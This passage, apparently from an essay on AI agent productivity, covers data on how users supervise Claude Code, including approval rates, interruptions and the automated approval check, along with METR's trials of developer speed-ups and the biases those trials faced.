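Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025.

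These minutes aren't comparable with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which measures how long tasks take people. Anthropic still concludes that users gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. That may well be right, but close supervision can be sensible even with a capable agent, because mistakes in real work can have consequences that mistakes in a METR test don't.

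At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

Supervision was also looser on complicated work. When agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

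Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic used Claude to classify these reasons, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that many interventions concern what the user wants and knows.

A short conversation before the work starts might prevent some of these problems. In the 12-hour example, suppose half of the failures come from misunderstanding the request, and the employee can prevent them all by spending half an hour on the agent's plan. The success rate then rises to 75%. Expected human time, including the extra half hour, falls from nine hours to 6.5, so the saving grows from three hours to 5.5.

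Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions, which could explain part of both changes.

Anthropic has since begun to replace most approvals with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. That is plausible if people approve almost everything, and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an approval rate of 93%. The automated check reduces interruptions during the work, but the user still has to review the result because a safe command can be part of a wrong solution.

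### Trials of people working with agents

Few employers know the success rate and checking time that the saving formula requires. Researchers can instead compare how long people take to do their work with and without AI.

In 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real issues, choosing at random which issues they could use AI for. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, according to a summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that people who know a project this well need little time to do a task themselves but still have to explain it to the AI and check its work. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

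METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which had started in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

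A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back even a few of the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight issues that take three hours each by hand and 2.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 64 hours to 26.4, a saving of 59%. If the developer submits only the eight shorter issues, the measured saving is 7%.

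Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while the agent was running. If a developer starts an agent, spends an hour on another project and then checks the result, it isn't clear how much of that hour to count toward the task. Some participants said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

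METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot study that avoided several of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

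Nobody in the pilot could hold back tasks. But because nobody had to work without AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. METR calls the note unpolished, and it covers only one task, which is unusually easy to check because anyone can time the script. The gain could be smaller on work that takes hours to review.

### Faster work and more valuable work

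Even an accurate speed-up can overstate the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated, at the median, that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to two times as valuable. Such estimates are unreliable, as the developers' expectations in 2025 showed, but there is a good reason for the two answers to differ.

Once people have AI, they change what they work on and take up many tasks because AI is good at them. METR (2026) argues in a separate note that the gain in value should lie between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI and the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

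Suppose a programmer would need ten hours to build an interactive chart that is worth only two hours of her time, so she wouldn't build it without an agent. With an agent, she gets the chart after spending an hour on instructions and checking. That is a tenfold speed-up and saves nine hours of work, but she gains the value of only one hour because she spent one hour on a chart worth two.
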